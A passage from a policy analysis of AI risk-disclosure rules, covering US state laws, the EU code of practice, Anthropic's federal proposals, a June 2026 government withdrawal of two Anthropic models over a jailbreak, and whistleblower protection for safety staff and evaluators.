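Under the order, officials no longer had to wait for a company to offer a briefing, and a company that had run several tests could not lawfully report only the alarming ones. But the order did not require companies to publish what they reported, so it did not help critics such as 1a3orn. It also covered only tests that a company had chosen to run, so a developer with no control group could have reported its red team's results in full and left officials as unsure about uplift as before.

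President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed making the reports quarterly but had not finished the rule. The revocation ended officials' legal right to the results but did not change what the public could read.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 did not restore that right for biology. Under the order, developers may give government agencies 30 days to review a new model before release, but the review is voluntary, classified and, as mattsbiodefense pointed out, limited to cybersecurity.

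### Three state laws

California acted first, and its law became the model for New York's and Illinois's. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, as *California SB 53* (2025). New York's governor signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 and became the first state to require independent audits, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

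All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In the table, "incidents" include catastrophes that a model helped to cause and model thefts that lead to injury. The European rules come from a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Rules | Published | Sent only to officials | What a company may redact | Who can challenge a redaction |
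|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework; a report on each new model, with summaries of risk assessments and their results | Summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models, usually every three months; incidents, within 15 days | Whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law | The state Attorney General, in court |
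| New York, from January 2027 | The same | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | The same | The state Attorney General, in court |
| Illinois, from January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | The same, plus a summary and a redacted copy of each audit | The same as in New York | The same | The auditor, in its report; the state Attorney General, in court |
| EU code of practice, enforceable through the AI Act since August 2026 | Summaries of the safety framework and of the report on each model, where these help to assess or reduce risk | The full framework and model report; serious incidents | From the summaries, details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | The European Commission, which receives the full versions |

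Under the state laws, a developer must publish a summary of a red-team finding like Anthropic's, but need not send the full results to anyone in government. The finding is not an incident, because nobody has been hurt, and it does not belong in the confidential reports on internal use, because it concerns what customers might do with a model. Officials in California may therefore know no more about a model's biological risks than the company publishes on its website.

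None of the laws defines "summary" or requires a score, so Anthropic's 2023 statement that the effect was "likely small today, but growing relatively fast" might have qualified as a summary.

A company that redacts a passage must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for at least five years. It does not have to explain leaving a number out of a summary, because that is not a redaction.

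Only the state Attorney General can sue to enforce the publication rules. A scientist who suspects that a company has redacted an embarrassing result by citing "public safety" can complain to that office. The Attorney General could argue that the redaction was not "necessary", as the laws require, but none of the three laws clearly gives the office a right to see the redacted passage first. It would presumably have to rely on its general powers of investigation.

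New York's original bill had a stronger arrangement, which would have let the Attorney General read a developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version moved oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and dropped independent audits. That office can still write rules requiring companies to report or publish more, so New York could ask for test scores without another law.

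California's legislature also weakened its bill before passing it. An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have required annual independent audits from 2030. Late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential, according to an analysis on the California Legislature's website. The new maximum is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for large developers. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

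### Two clauses that bear on the 2023 warnings

The state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon counts. But the definition excludes information that is already publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model.

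That is close to 1a3orn's principle of substitution, and it faces the same objection, that a chatbot can add to the danger by explaining public facts to a beginner. A regulator could argue that a chatbot tutoring a beginner is not substantially similar to a journal article. Comparing the chatbot with a search engine would be the best way to settle the argument, but the laws do not require this.

The other clause forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. As worded, it covers private briefings to officials as well as published documents, and it applies to exaggeration as well as false reassurance. Only large developers face a penalty, and the clause exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. That exemption would probably protect a forecast like the one Amodei gave the Senate, but it would be less likely to protect a company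 that reported one alarming trial and concealed two that found nothing.

### What an Illinois auditor can see

From 2028, every large developer covered by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* must hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes.

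The auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the section of the law that contains its disclosure duties, a job no other US state gives to an outsider. The section also covers redactions and misleading statements, so an auditor could report that a company had blacked out a passage without good reason.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other and the payment cannot depend on the result. The law requires the auditor to have access to experts in the safety of AI models, but not to a biologist. An auditor without one could confirm that the developer had run the tests it promised without noticing that they were too easy.

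The developer can also redact the audit report before the state receives it. If officials ask to see the report, the law guarantees them only a version "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes. But the law as written gives a private auditor a clearer right to the evidence than it gives the state.

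### Europe gives officials more

The EU's AI Act covers developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to qualify. The Act's code of practice is a voluntary tool for complying, as Georgetown University's CSET explains, and a company can instead show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant to only a small number of providers, and the experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15.

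A company that follows the code gives the Commission's AI Office its full safety framework, and a full report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. The company may redact the model report only where national security law requires it. That exception could matter for biology, because US export controls might prevent an American company from sending its most hazardous findings to the AI Office.

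The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, also requires a company to estimate when its models will exceed the highest level of risk they have reached so far. The company must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. The AI Office could therefore ask a company to link the growth in computing to a particular ability, which Amodei's 2023 forecast did not do.

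The public sees much less. Companies publish only summaries, and only when this helps to assess or reduce risk. EU confidentiality rules protect what companies send to the AI Office. EU residents can ask the Commission for a document and challenge a refusal in court, but the exceptions for commercial interests and public security would probably cover most red-team results.

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce these duties by demanding information, getting access to models and ordering recalls. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, this is a far more serious threat than the penalties in the American states.

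### Anthropic's federal proposals

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed a US federal law that would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months. It included a good test for redactions. Someone who reads only the public information should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone who has seen everything. Only a person who has read both versions can apply this test, so an independent evaluator would read the unredacted report and publish a view on whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered.

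On 16 October Politico published a different document, a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

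In June, Anthropic had only suggested exploring a licensing system and had listed court enforcement as one of several options, so the draft did not flatly contradict its proposals on either. Licences could also shut out small evaluation groups when there are already too few. But Anthropic had also opposed overriding state law unless the federal rules at least matched the strongest measures in its own framework, and had wanted any override to be narrow. The critics had good reason to compare the draft with that standard.

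Proof of imminent catastrophe would be especially hard to provide in biology, because evidence of uplift usually shows that an attack has become somewhat easier, not that one is about to happen. A well-run trial could show that a model triples a novice's chances, and the government might still be unable to name an attacker or a date. The judge would also have to examine hazardous evidence in private. Without a court, however, a company can lose a product because of a claim that nobody outside the government has tested.

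### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos had strong hacking abilities, and Anthropic had at first limited it to selected companies and agencies so that they could strengthen their defences. Fable, the version for the general public, had safeguards, but officials feared that users could get past them and reach the underlying hacking abilities.

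Hersman reports that Anthropic disputed the decision and described the trigger as a "narrow, nonuniversal jailbreak", a way past the safeguards that worked only in limited circumstances. SecureBio says that the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using Fable, and that Anthropic then withdrew it worldwide. If so, the government demanded less than a complete shutdown, though a company would struggle to check every user's nationality in that time.

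Both sides could have been right about the weakness. A method that works for only a few requests is narrow, but it is still serious if one of those requests leads to a damaging attack. To judge between them, an outsider would need to know how often the method worked, what kinds of help it produced, and whether other public models would give the same help. Publishing those facts would not reveal the method, but neither Hersman nor SecureBio could cite published answers. Hersman wrote that even the government and the company lacked a shared factual basis.

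Anthropic restored access to both models on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government, but the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose its restrictions. Customers had been without access for 18 days and had not learned whether the government had been too cautious or the company not cautious enough.

In 2023 a company warned officials about evidence that the public could not see. This time officials gave the warning, and the company said they were overreacting. Secrecy again left the public unable to judge the warning. A reviewer with security clearance could have tested the weakness and published an attestation within days, but there was no standing arrangement for appointing one.

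A similar dispute about biology would be harder to settle. SecureBio points out that an AI model can carry out a cyberattack directly, while a biological attack also needs materials, equipment and laboratory work. Officials would have no clear threshold, and if they had to decide in an afternoon, they could probably rely only on quiz scores and experts' opinions.

### Who would read the reports?

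A government's right to see evidence is of little use if nobody there can judge it. The White House's biosecurity team once had as many as 30 people but shrank until, at times, nobody there worked solely on the subject, according to former officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*. The replacements have included a part-time researcher from RAND, an Air Force doctor, two CIA employees with little expertise in the field and a junior fellow without a security clearance, who could not have read a classified assessment of an AI model.

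The former officials spoke anonymously, and some had worked only for the previous administration or for both. But a White House official did not address the staffing changes when the newspaper asked about them. The official said the administration's commitment to AI and biological safety was clear, and that its predecessor's DNA-screening policy had been inadequate despite the staff devoted to it. President Trump had ordered a revised policy by August 2025, but it had not appeared a year after that deadline.

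The government has begun to rebuild, reviving its pandemic office when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026. Politico reported a new White House initiative on biological risks that August. OpenAI had recently briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on the subject. OpenAI chose what to present, as Anthropic had in its 2023 meetings, but the White House may now have fewer specialists to question the company.

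Under the state laws, reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's financial regulator and Illinois's emergency management agency. None of these is an obvious place to find people who can assess a virology trial. New York and Illinois can charge developers for the cost of administering their laws, so those two have a way to pay for specialists.

Europe has a similar shortage. In 2025 the experts who led drafting of the EU code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which recruited leading researchers with higher pay and faster hiring even though it had no regulations to enforce.

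### Can employees speak to outside evaluators?

Employees may know that a company has left something out of a report. California protects staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents when they report that they reasonably believe their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, or that it has broken the disclosure law. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Illinois adds its emergency management agency to the list.

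Neither list includes third-party evaluators. An earlier version of California's whistleblower protection covered contractors, but the final law does not. The people who red-teamed Anthropic's model for Gryphon in 2023 were contractors, so the law would not protect someone in their position today. New York's final law has no whistleblower clause. In Europe, the code's lead drafters warned that existing protections had gaps and asked for a dedicated reporting channel, which the Commission opened in November 2025.

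The omission of evaluators became important in October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

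Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with the evaluation group METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the case had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public cannot tell who is right without knowing what the three shared and what permission they had. A company must be able to punish staff who leak secrets, and an evaluator does not need to know every secret. But employees who see colleagues lose their jobs after speaking to METR may become more guarded, whatever the real reason for the dismissals. Staff interviews like those METR requested at Anthropic are useful only if employees feel free to contradict their employer.

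As California's law is worded, talking to METR about a catastrophic risk would not by itself count as a protected disclosure. The researchers might have other rights under employment law. Anthropic's June proposals would protect reports to the government and "other appropriate recipients", a phrase that could cover evaluators but does not name them.

The same gap is more awkward in Illinois. Auditors there will be entitled to a company's documents, but an employee who tells an auditor that a document is misleading has no specific protection under the Act. The legislature could fix this by adding auditors to the list of protected recipients before the first audits begin in 2028.
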